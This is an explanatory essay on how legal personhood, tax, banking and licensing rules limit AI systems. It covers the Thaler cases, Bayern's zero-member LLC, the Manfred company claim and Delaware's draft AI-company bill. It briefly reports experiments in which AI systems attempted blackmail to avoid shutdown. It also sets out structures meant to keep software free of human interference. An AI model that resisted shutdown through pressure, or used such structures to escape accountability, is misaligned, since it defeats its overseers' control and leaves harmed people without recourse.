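# Legal personhood, licences and banking access as limits on what AI-assisted groups and AI systems can do

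## Why do so many actions require a legal person?

A legal person is anyone or anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being is one, and so is a registered body such as a company or a charity. Much of organised life depends on this status. A lease needs a legal person as its tenant, a bank account needs one as its holder, and a court needs one as the defendant before it can award damages. AI systems are not legal persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveyed the law and found that AI counts as an object, like a car or a pet dog, wherever courts or legislatures have ruled.

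AI now does a good deal of the skilled work that organisations need. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts towards a goal with little human supervision, can draft a company's charter, fill in its tax return and write its legal arguments. But it cannot be the accountable person, meaning the human or organisation that a court or regulator can fine, sue, strike off or imprison for what happens. Many activities have gates, which are points where the activity cannot lawfully or practically continue until someone identifies, registers or licenses an accountable person.

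Requiring a legal person affects AI-assisted groups and AI systems differently. A small group of people may use AI to do the work of a much larger staff, but each member is already a legal person, so meeting the requirement takes time, fees and some loss of privacy. An AI system acting with no human in charge has no legal person to put forward, so the same requirement may block it completely.

### Natural and juristic persons

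Lawyers call human beings natural persons and registered bodies juristic persons. As Alexander and colleagues explain, the law creates a company but only recognises a human, who would exist without it. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) follow tradition in crediting the idea of a juristic person to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary on church law explained how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul.

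A small business shows the practical gains of legal personhood. Suppose two friends run a bakery without registering anything. They both own the ovens and sign the lease, and a customer who slips on the floor can pursue both of them for everything they have. Once they form a company, the company owns the ovens, holds the lease, and continues if one of them dies. The customer now sues the company. If she wins $500,000 and the company owns $20,000, she ordinarily gets $20,000, plus whatever an insurer pays. The owners lose only what they put in, which is called limited liability.

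In 1897 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the debts of a company that Aron Salomon had formed from his boot business. Salomon held all but six of its roughly 20,000 shares, but the judges treated the company as a separate person whose debts were not his. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) still cites the case for the rule that a company is distinct from its members. Limited liability does not follow automatically from personhood, and legislatures have sometimes granted it to humans directly. An 1851 Act of Congress, for example, capped a shipowner's liability for collisions between ships at the value of the owner's interest in the ship and its freight, so long as the owner had no part in causing them.

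The protection has limits. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and reach the owners if they used the company for fraud or injustice, as the law professor Simon Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). Directors and officers can also be personally liable for what they do in the company's name. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a registry they designed for AI agents, describe this as a tether, meaning that legal responsibility leads back to identifiable humans however separate the company is.

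### Ships, rivers and the people who answer for them

Companies are at least made of people. Ships and rivers are not, and lawyers have treated both as persons of a kind.

A claimant who cannot find a ship's owner can ask a court to seize the ship itself, and the case then carries the ship's name. Missouri law let people sue boats by name, so in the 1860s a boat owner there, Adolph Heinecke, both defended a case and appealed it in his steamboat's name. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow this in *Steamboat Burns* (1869). Justice Miller wrote that a state could not give "an inanimate object, without sense or reason or legal capacity" the right to bring proceedings in the federal courts, and that some person with an interest in the boat had to appear. Heinecke was free to try again under his own name. In 1952 a federal appeals court, in *Smith v. The Mormacdale*, called the ship's personality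 "a mere convenient conceptual tool", since the employer pays when an injured worker sues the employer's ship.

Under the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the Whanganui River in New Zealand is a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. An office called Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's "human face", acts in the river's name and takes responsibility for its liabilities. Two people hold the office. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the Crown nominates the other. *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017) named Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira as the first pair. The Auditor-General audits the office, and for tax purposes the river and the office are the same person. A claimant can therefore serve papers on the office, which must meet the river's debts, but the two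 appointees are not personally liable for acts done in good faith.

Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person is strictly an organisation of humans with duties towards the river, and never the river itself. This fits poorly with the New Zealand text, which declares the river itself, from the mountains to the sea, to be the person. The dispute makes little practical difference, because the river can't sign anything or sue anyone until its appointees act.

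### The Thaler cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has repeatedly tried to have machines legally recognised as inventors and authors. He built AI systems and named them, instead of himself, on patent and copyright applications for what they produced.

Stephen Thaler listed DABUS, a piece of software, as the sole inventor on two patent applications. The patent office refused them, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the judges read as a human being. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022), they relied partly on their earlier ruling that corporations and sovereigns cannot be inventors. The requirement is therefore stricter than legal personhood, since a company can own a patent but a human must have done the inventing. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal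 in April 2023.

Copyright was a harder case, because the Copyright Act does not define "author". In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Thaler had listed his "Creativity Machine" as the author of a picture it made and himself as the owner. The D.C. Circuit inferred the meaning of "author" from the rest of the statute. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and a machine cannot own property. Protection lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A widow or children can inherit certain rights, a transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their work. Judge Millett conceded that no single one of these provisions is essential to being an author. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote copyrightable books when the law forbade them to own the copyright. But she reasoned that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human.

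Thaler's best reply was that companies already count as authors of what their employees write. The court answered that the Act says only that an employer is "considered" the author, which transfers to the employer a right that began with a human. This reading relies heavily on one word, but it fits the rest of the statute. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The justices can still take up human authorship later, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

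Both rulings interpret statutes, so Congress could change the answer. Under them, people who use AI can still seek protection for their work, but an AI system cannot. The D.C. Circuit stressed that a human who makes a work with AI can register it, and Thaler lost the chance to argue that he was the author himself only because he raised the point too late. Naming a person as the author does not always work, however. The Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, although the application named a human.

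### Three people and a health charity

Suppose three people in the United States want to run a non-profit that gives health advice, with AI agents answering most of the questions. They also want to take donations, employ a few staff and campaign for a law on drug prices. Wherever the founders need approval, an official or a firm checks for one or more of four things: identity, competence, money at stake, and someone to punish.

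1. Incorporate. The founders file a short charter with a state office and name directors. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). The check is for identity, and it is a weak one, since filing offices mostly take the names as given. (Other company forms have looser rules, which is where the idea of a company run by software comes from.)
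2. Get a tax number. The federal tax agency wants a named human, with a tax number of their own, as the "responsible party". That establishes identity. It also helps to supply someone to punish, because a person who controls the payroll and wilfully keeps back the tax withheld from wages can owe it personally.
3. Open a bank account. The bank must verify who its customer is and will ask for a human who controls the organisation. This is an identity check again, and a more serious one.
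4. Take card payments. A payment processor repeats the identity check and then looks at the money. Donors can reverse card payments, and the processor may have to cover refunds that the charity cannot, so it may hold back part of the takings.
5. Meet licensing rules. General health information needs no licence. Advice about one patient's diagnosis or treatment may count as practising medicine, which states reserve for licensed humans. The check is for competence, and a licensing board can punish by taking the licence away.
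6. Register to lobby. Once paid staff spend enough time lobbying Congress, the organisation must register and name them. Nobody sets an exam or asks for a deposit. The purpose is identity, with penalties for failing to file.
7. Go to court. In federal court a licensed lawyer must speak for the non-profit. Any of the founders could represent themselves there, but not the organisation. The judge gets a competent advocate and someone to punish for false statements.

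The founders can pass all seven. They will probably need to pay a clinician and a lawyer, and some of their names will appear in public registers. Their AI agents can prepare nearly all of the paperwork. The list also requires surprisingly few humans. The same three people would be enough whether the charity answered a hundred questions a day or a million, unless the licensing rules required a clinician to review each answer.

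An AI system on its own would stop at the first or second step, and without a tax number it would not reach the third. It could look for a human willing to lend a name, but that human would then be the accountable person and carry the risk. Software does not need personhood to do business for someone else, however. Chesterman points out that American law already lets electronic agents conclude contracts on behalf of a user, who is bound by them much as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen.

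Meeting these requirements does not settle who is liable if an AI agent later misbehaves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of a human team, and finds that it is difficult to hold the founder liable for what the agents do autonomously. It would be similarly difficult to hold the charity's directors liable.

### What the gates are for, and whom they keep out

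One purpose of requiring a legal person is deterrence, since people who could lose their savings, their licence or their liberty tend to take care. Companies are a harder case, and *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts a long dispute over whether fines can punish or deter an entity that nobody can imprison. Courts have responded by holding companies liable for what employees do at work and by treating senior officers' intentions as the company's own. An AI system may have no such employee or officer. Some also worry that people would use AI systems to escape blame. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky legislator, has proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

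The D.C. Circuit thought a court could not deter an AI system itself, remarking that machines do not respond to economic incentives. Arbel and colleagues disagree, at least about the agents now emerging. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goal, so the threat of losing them should give a competent agent a reason to behave. The evidence so far is thin. They cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. These suggest that a system may react to a threat against its goals, but they do not show that it would obey the law to avoid a fine.

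The second purpose of these requirements is compensation, which they serve badly. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause. Chesterman calls such liability an empty formality if the person owns nothing. The objection is sound, but it applies to many companies too. The three founders can incorporate with almost no money, and an injured patient would then depend on the charity's insurance, if it had any, or on a claim against a human who was personally at fault.

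The case for traceability is stronger. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent in the chain used a defence contractor's network. The FBI can easily find the household, but not which company's agent made the decision, and several of the agents no longer exist. The remedy is to tie each AI action to a human, which Arbel and colleagues compare to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Courts can already do this when the chain is short. When Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, a Canadian tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

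The main complaint about these requirements is that they protect incumbents. In North Carolina, practising dentists dominated the state's dental board, which sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth after dentists had complained about their low prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board had no automatic immunity from competition law. The complaint is strongest against checks on competence, because the people who set the standard may be the applicant's competitors. Identity checks put small groups at a disadvantage because they take roughly the same work for three volunteers as for a hospital chain. AI that fills in the forms will reduce that burden, but it will do less for people with no identity papers, a problem common enough that the United Nations has included legal identity for everyone in its development goals.

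## Can software run a company under existing law?

An AI system cannot form a company in its own name, because only a person can sign the papers. But a human could form one, bind it to follow the AI system's decisions, and then leave. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows this. If he is right, software can in effect own property, make contracts and go to court, although no legislature has given it any rights.

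### Bayern's four steps

The argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of company. Its owners are its "members", and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A human founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular computer program decides.
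3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that run the program, along with any rights in the software.
4. The founder withdraws, and nobody takes the founder's place.

Bayern calls the result a zero-member LLC. The program still has no rights, but the company does, and the operating agreement makes the program's decisions the company's own acts.

The software that runs a company can be simple. *Algorithmic Entities*, by the UCLA law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018), quotes one of Bayern's examples, a network of vending machines whose software pays people in Bitcoin to install and restock them. The software does need some way to answer a lawsuit, because a company that ignores one can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with power only to defend the company.

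The first and third steps are uncontroversial. The founder is a human who signs in the ordinary way, and LLCs can own machines and software. The second has drawn one objection, from the law professor Lauren Scholz, who argued that a contract deferring to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make the terms as definite as necessary. That seems right for a vending-machine program but is less clear for a modern AI agent, which may answer the same question differently on different days. Bayern's technique works only if someone can prove to a court what the system decided, so the company would have to keep reliable records.

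An LLC also needs a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires the agent's name, street address and signed acceptance. This is a weak obstacle because firms do the job for a fee, which the software could keep paying after the founder left. The firm receives lawsuits against the company but is not liable for what the company did.

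### Does the company survive its last member?

Most of the dispute concerns the founder's withdrawal. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the 90 days are a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove. The model statute's official commentary supports this reading, since it says the agreement can override every ground for dissolution except dissolution by a court or by state officials. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Virginia sets no default limit.

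Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argued against the idea in a series of blog posts in 2017 and a law review article in 2019. By Bayern's account, Scherer argued that because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition does not apply where "the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for a period without members. Scherer also relied on the statute's description of a manager as "him or her". This is a poor argument because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

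Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording of these provisions, but their purpose is harder to reconcile with his reading. The model statute and Virginia's law allow companies without members largely so that lawyers can keep "shelf" companies ready for a buyer, and Bayern accepts that these differ from a company run by software. New York's 180 days look like a grace period for replacing a member who has died or left. A judge could accept all these temporary gaps in membership and still refuse to let a founder make one permanent. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading "questionable" under both the New York statute and the uniform act.

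A dissolved company can still sue, defend itself and sell its property while someone winds up its affairs, which may take years. Bayern points out that software might control this stage too. But the company's remaining business by then is to pay its debts and close, so the scheme would no longer serve most of the founder's purposes.

Bayern thinks judges would rarely have to decide whether they could set the arrangement aside, since a company does not have to show its operating agreement to the people it deals with. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it and sue. They have suffered no obvious harm that a court could remedy, and it would be strange to return the house to the seller and let the seller keep the money too.

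This argument is persuasive about neighbours, but an unpaid supplier or a tax authority would have a real claim and a reason to investigate who runs the company. Bayern accepts that the state can regulate, sue or dissolve it like any other LLC. The supplier might still recover little, because a creditor who pierced the corporate veil would find no current owner to hold liable.

German lawyers have argued over companies without members since Max Hachenburg wrote about them in 1915. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues explain that a German limited company needs a member at the start but can lose its last one, for example by inheriting that member's shares. Hachenburg thought such a company could continue indefinitely. The prevailing view today is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One reason is that it has nobody to make decisions,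 but Bayern and colleagues think this reason is much weaker if software can make them.

### Companies that own each other, and members without power

Bayern has two fallbacks in case courts require an LLC to have members. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives both an operating agreement that defers to the software. A becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both, leaving each company with exactly one member. LoPucki doubts the zero-member version but accepts that this one would work. Delaware's corporation law stops shares held in this circular way from voting, because directors could otherwise use them to entrench themselves, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule.

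The other fallback keeps human members but takes away their power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any business decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 members, so eleven refusals can block it, and the founder pays twenty members to always vote no. In a simpler version, four humans who support the project require unanimity before anyone can interfere with the software, and sign contracts promising not to do so.

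Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC at a member's request, but they rarely do. In a New York case, an appellate court considered whether the company could still achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. A company whose agreement puts software in charge might easily pass that test, since it is doing what its founder intended.

Bayern distinguishes both fallbacks from an alternative in which the founder stays on as sole member and does not interfere with the software. That founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits, so the software would operate freely only as long as the founder allowed it. That may be enough for many practical purposes, and it raises none of the legal doubts.

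Only one state has to accept any of these structures, because the law of the state where a company was formed generally governs its internal affairs, even in other states.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki takes Bayern's argument seriously and finds it alarming. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if an algorithm controls it, no human takes part in its decisions, and no human can modify the algorithm. He thinks such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime, because police cannot catch a program in the ordinary way and courts cannot imprison it. One of his examples is a company that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of other companies. Founders could also have benign motives, and LoPucki allows that a program might carry out a donor's wishes more faithfully than a charity's human trustees would.

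In his account, the company gives the AI an identity. Customers and suppliers see an ordinary business and don't know that software controls it. Governments would struggle to respond, partly because American states don't find out who controls the companies they register and partly because the states compete for registrations. Company fees and taxes made up 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. If one state banned algorithmic entities, those entities could move to another.

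Bayern replies that potential for abuse is a reason to deal with the abuse. Buyers of expensive New York flats have used LLCs to hide their names, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason. This answers Scherer better than it answers LoPucki, who objects that the authorities may not know whom to deal with.

Still, much of the danger LoPucki describes would exist even if the company had members. A criminal could remain the owner, hide behind the same anonymity and let an AI system do the work. Removing the human owner adds a narrower danger, which is that the company would carry on after its founder died, went to prison or had second thoughts. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp" that AI systems would run but humans would own, so that investigators could trace its actions to somebody.

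LoPucki also expected cost to hold such companies back for a while. In 2018 he estimated the price of a computer able to run a complex business at $500,000 to $1 million. Small firms can now rent capable AI agents for a tiny fraction of that.

### The human on the tax form

Bayern and his critics argue mainly about company law, but federal tax rules may be the more serious obstacle. The health charity's founders had to name a "responsible party" to get a tax number, or employer identification number (EIN), from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines this as someone who owns or controls the organisation and manages its money, directly or indirectly. The responsible party "must be a person, not an entity", with an exception only for government bodies.

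The National Law Review confirms that "person" here means a human being. That person must normally give a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, although people who are ineligible for both can be exempt. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* says that someone with authority to bind the company must also sign the form, and that a nominee, who acts for the company in name only, cannot sign it.

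Bayern's founder could meet these requirements when applying. After withdrawing, the founder would no longer control the company, which would have 60 days to tell the IRS who had taken over but no eligible person to name. The IRS might not notice, and the number might keep working, but the company would be breaking the rule for as long as it existed.

The fallbacks also have trouble meeting this rule. Companies A and B cannot name each other as the responsible party, because neither is human. The 1,000 members are human, but the responsible party must have real control, and the founder chose them so that they would have none. Keeping people away from the software therefore makes it harder to find someone who can truthfully be named on the form.

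The rule also makes it harder for software to create further companies by itself. LoPucki quotes Bayern's remark that legal personhood is "like fire", since anyone who has it can pass it on. That may be true under company law, because an existing company can often form another. Companies could once use their own tax numbers to obtain more, but the IRS ended this, so each new company applying for a number now needs a human, though the same human can serve for many companies.

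### Manfred's company

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a small project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without any direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank pointed to the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. The agent also had a federal tax number, an insured American bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to TradeBytes. Claw Times reports that ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, told the news site CoinDesk by email that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had done this before.

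The Ohio registration is the easiest claim for an outsider to check, because the state publishes company filings. But it can show only that the company exists, not whose idea it was or who typed in the details. Ohio requires "one or more persons" to execute the founding document, and Manfred is not a person. So a human or an existing company must have signed, unless the filing was defective. The registered agent must have signed too.

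The tax number raises the same difficulty. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN*, a technology company's blog post, says that no human signed the founding documents, then explains why this is hard to believe. Either ClawBank gave the IRS a human's name, in which case Manfred was not officially in charge, or the form was inaccurate. If the form named a human, Conder is the obvious candidate, but ClawBank's public statements do not establish whose name it gave. Its assurance that the company "operates within existing U.S. frameworks" would be consistent with a human name on the form.

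A bank must also identify the people behind a business account, and Manfred has no passport. JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed to have a bank account in a manifesto published before the Ohio registration. If it did have one then, the account must originally have belonged to a person or another company. The legal information site Terms.law notes that LLCs formed in Ohio do not have to file federal ownership reports, so those reports are unlikely to clear this up.

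The only evidence that Manfred acted without direct instruction is the developer's word, and ClawBank had a service to advertise. In the same post, it announced that other agents could use its tools for forming companies. The claim may still be true in a limited sense, because ClawBank had given Manfred those tools, and an agent with such tools and a broad goal might well use them without being told to.

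Manfred did not control its company under LoPucki's definition, even if everything ClawBank announced was accurate. ClawBank had built Manfred to trade cryptocurrency, but the trading feature was not ready. Conder expected to add it by the end of May, which means the developer could still modify Manfred. Manfred may have shown that an AI agent can complete the paperwork from beginning to end, which is useful to anyone who wants a company and can supply a human name for the forms.

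### Meow, and the human customer

Meow, an American financial technology company, sells much the same service but makes fewer claims about autonomy. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced on May 28 that an AI agent could set up an LLC or other business in any US state, open its bank account, issue a company card and send the first invoice in one conversation with the customer. The customer starts by pasting a prompt into a chatbot such as Claude.

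The customer also keeps control of the money. By default, the agent cannot make payments by itself. The customer decides which kinds of transfer to allow, sets daily and per-payment limits, and completes sensitive actions through a secure link outside the chat. A Meow press release from the month before described agents sending and receiving payments "all autonomously", which can also be accurate if the customer has switched on those permissions.

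Arvanaghi writes that "each agent can run its own LLC", but the tax rule still requires a human for each one, usually the customer. Meow encourages customers to create a separate company for every new product or experiment, so that problems in one don't spread to the rest. Large businesses have long used subsidiaries this way. An agent that handles the forms makes the same protection practical for one person with a dozen small projects, but that person's creditors may find that each company holds very little.

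### Starting a company and running one

At a July 2025 meeting of Delaware's AI commission, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said that AI agents could raise money or buy companies. But she said an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. She then asked the commission whether the state should allow agents to start LLCs.

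A year later she published an article with John Nay, founder of Norm Ai, a company working with Delaware on a new legal form for businesses managed by AI. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, recall Nay's 2023 argument that several states have no clear legal bar to an AI agent running a company "with no human at the helm". Nay is not an official, and his company has a stake in the project.

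The two positions are compatible because Patibanda-Sanchez was talking about starting a company in Delaware, and Nay about running one in states he did not name. Bayern's technique is consistent with both, since a human starts the company and then leaves. Neither statement binds a court, and the lack of a clear bar is much weaker than permission. Delaware's proposed form would still keep one member, a person or another entity, who would have to ensure that the company has enough capital.

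## Should AI-run companies get a legal form of their own, or be forbidden?

Delaware is considering a law that would let an AI agent be the official manager of a company. A state committee proposed it in June 2026 as a draft bill for a new business form called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would confine AICs to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. Several other states have instead passed laws denying that AI can be a legal person.

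The bill was still an unintroduced draft on November 19, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Because it creates a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26 to request documents about the bill.

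Delaware has a financial motive to create a new type of company. Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, puts the state's income from company taxes and fees at more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

### What the draft would allow

In an AIC, an AI agent would manage the business and exactly one owner, called the member, would supply the money. The company could own property, make contracts and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that it could also sue at the agent's direction, but the draft allows only the member to sue to enforce the company's rights.

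A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would decide who takes part. Applicants would list the Delaware rules they want the committee to waive, and each regulator could veto a waiver of its own rules. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply in full. An applicant would have to swear that it can shut down its agent. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a test and order the company dissolved, for example if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the law.

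The member would have to keep the company "adequately capitalized". Roughly, this means the company must have enough money for its line of business, and its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount. It must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The Secretary of State would set the minimum. The draft contains no figure, so nobody can yet judge how well the requirement would protect people harmed by an AIC.

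The most original provisions concern what an AI agent knows and intends, which courts often have to decide in cases of fraud and other wrongdoing. The draft presumes that the agent and its company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. Suppose an AIC sells a cleaning product that gives off a toxic gas when mixed with bleach. An injured buyer would not need to find a message in which the agent discussed the danger, because a model trained on chemistry textbooks could have worked it out. For a modern AI system, the presumption of knowledge covers much of what humans have published. The draft does not specify what evidence would overcome it.

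Read literally, the draft bill would let an AIC deal with companies but not with ordinary shoppers. An AIC could test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individual humans are not entities. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent named Luna has chosen stock, set prices and hired employees since April. Under this definition, a shop like that could not serve its customers as an AIC. The definition is probably a mistake, since the bill would also have AICs tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

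The timetable has a similar problem, because the final report could come after the law has expired. A test could last up to 24 months and the whole sandbox 30 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment. The final report isn't due until six months after the last test ends, and interim reports are optional. So when the law expires, legislators might not yet have the full record that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the trial to give them for deciding what comes next.

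Most of the record would also be confidential. The public could not obtain what companies submit under Delaware's freedom of information law, although officials could share it with other agencies or a grand jury. An AIC must tell its counterparties the member's name, the end date of the test and where to complain, but a bystander hit by its delivery robot would not have received that notice.

### Where a human is still necessary

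During the trial, only entities organised under Delaware law could apply, and each successful applicant would become the member of its own AIC. Another part of the draft allows individual members, but the sandbox rules override it, so a person who wanted to run an AIC would first need to form an ordinary company.

Humans still have supporting roles. The applicant must name an individual as its contact with the state, and the member can act through a human representative. The AIC's registered agent must have a human officer, director or managing agent who is generally at its Delaware office during business hours. The registered agent must also serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, presumably to prevent anyone from setting one up solely to serve AI companies. None of these people has to own any part of the member, and none becomes liable for the AI agent's conduct merely by holding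 the role.

Suppose Dana owns an LLC, which owns a second LLC, which is the member of an AIC. The AIC's public certificate names the second LLC. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware does not require an LLC's certificate to name its owners. The federal government also currently exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. An injured customer could find the second LLC and the registered agent but might never find Dana. The IRS would ask for a person's name for each tax number, but it does not publish those names.

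The committee could insist on learning who Dana is, because it can demand any information it considers necessary, and applicants cannot appeal to a court if it rejects them. So the draft lets the committee decide whether to trace each AIC to a human owner, instead of making this a condition of entry.

The draft is much stricter about companies with no owner. Unlike Bayern's zero-member LLC, an AIC would dissolve if it had no member, and its operating agreement could not change that. If the AI agent stopped working, the member would have to appoint a replacement within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. One AIC could not own another. However, the draft does not rule out Bayern's fallback of two LLCs that own each other, with one of them serving as the AIC's member.

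### Would the liability shield hold?

The draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the sandbox to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. But an ordinary LLC already protects its owner from the company's debts, whether humans or AI systems make the decisions. The AIC would add protection against one argument: that the company and its AI were merely the owner's instrument, so the owner should pay for what they did. The owner could defeat that argument if the AIC had enough capital at the time.

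Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether the AIC would protect its owner. Jenkins is more worried that it might, and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

Owners have good reason to share Lipton's doubt. Under the draft, a member would lose protection by using the AIC for a "willful violation of law". The draft defines this more broadly than the usual sense of a deliberate violation, to include anyone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member would also remain liable under other laws for its own conduct, which could include carelessness in choosing or configuring the agent.

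The duty to supply capital may be a bigger flaw. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC has $200,000, no debts and a required minimum of $100,000. Its agent then causes $5 million of damage. The company would need about $4.9 million more to meet the minimum. On a literal reading, the victims could demand that sum from the member, even though another clause protects the member from the company's debts.

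A court would have to reconcile these provisions. It might decide that the duty to add capital covers ordinary business needs but not a disaster, since otherwise the shield would protect almost nobody. Until a court ruled, a cautious owner could not rely on the shield and might prefer an ordinary LLC, which also avoids the AIC's application, supervision and $1,000 annual tax. An AIC could reduce the owner's risk by buying insurance for its member. But *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for company directors and officers, describes the AIC as possibly an entirely new challenge for that industry.

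The companies most willing to accept the trial's supervision are likely to be the ones that need it least. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without an accountable home in the United States, autonomous commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous systems. That may be true of some legitimate businesses, but an owner who wants anonymity has no reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

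### Do laws against AI personhood stop AI-run companies?

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Tennessee legislators took up a similar bill, SB 837.

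None of these laws prevents an AI system from running a company. The company is already a legal person, and the AI is software that it uses. A human could own an Idaho LLC and follow an AI agent's advice on every decision, without anyone claiming that the agent has rights. Even Delaware's draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only where the text refers to a company's manager. Utah could probably recognise an AIC as a company without giving its manager any legal status.

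These laws treat personhood as one status that an AI system either has or lacks. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest treating it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. A legislature could, for instance, make an AI system answerable in court without letting it vote. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that states gave legal personhood to companies and foundations for practical reasons unrelated to consciousness. These arguments show that limited personhood is possible, but not that it is necessary, since a company can already be sued and provide the assets to pay a claim.

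Ohio's House Bill 469 goes much further than the laws in Idaho and Utah. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as managers, directors or officers of companies, which would threaten Bayern's kind of LLC. But a human could take the title of manager and approve whatever the agent proposed without reading it, and that might be enough for Manfred's company in Ohio to satisfy the ban. An investigator would struggle to tell such a manager from one who considers each proposal.

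Under Kentucky's bill to stop people from using AI to escape criminal liability, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the accused human had committed the crime, not who was really managing the company. But the bill would not help a victim who wants compensation from a company with no money.

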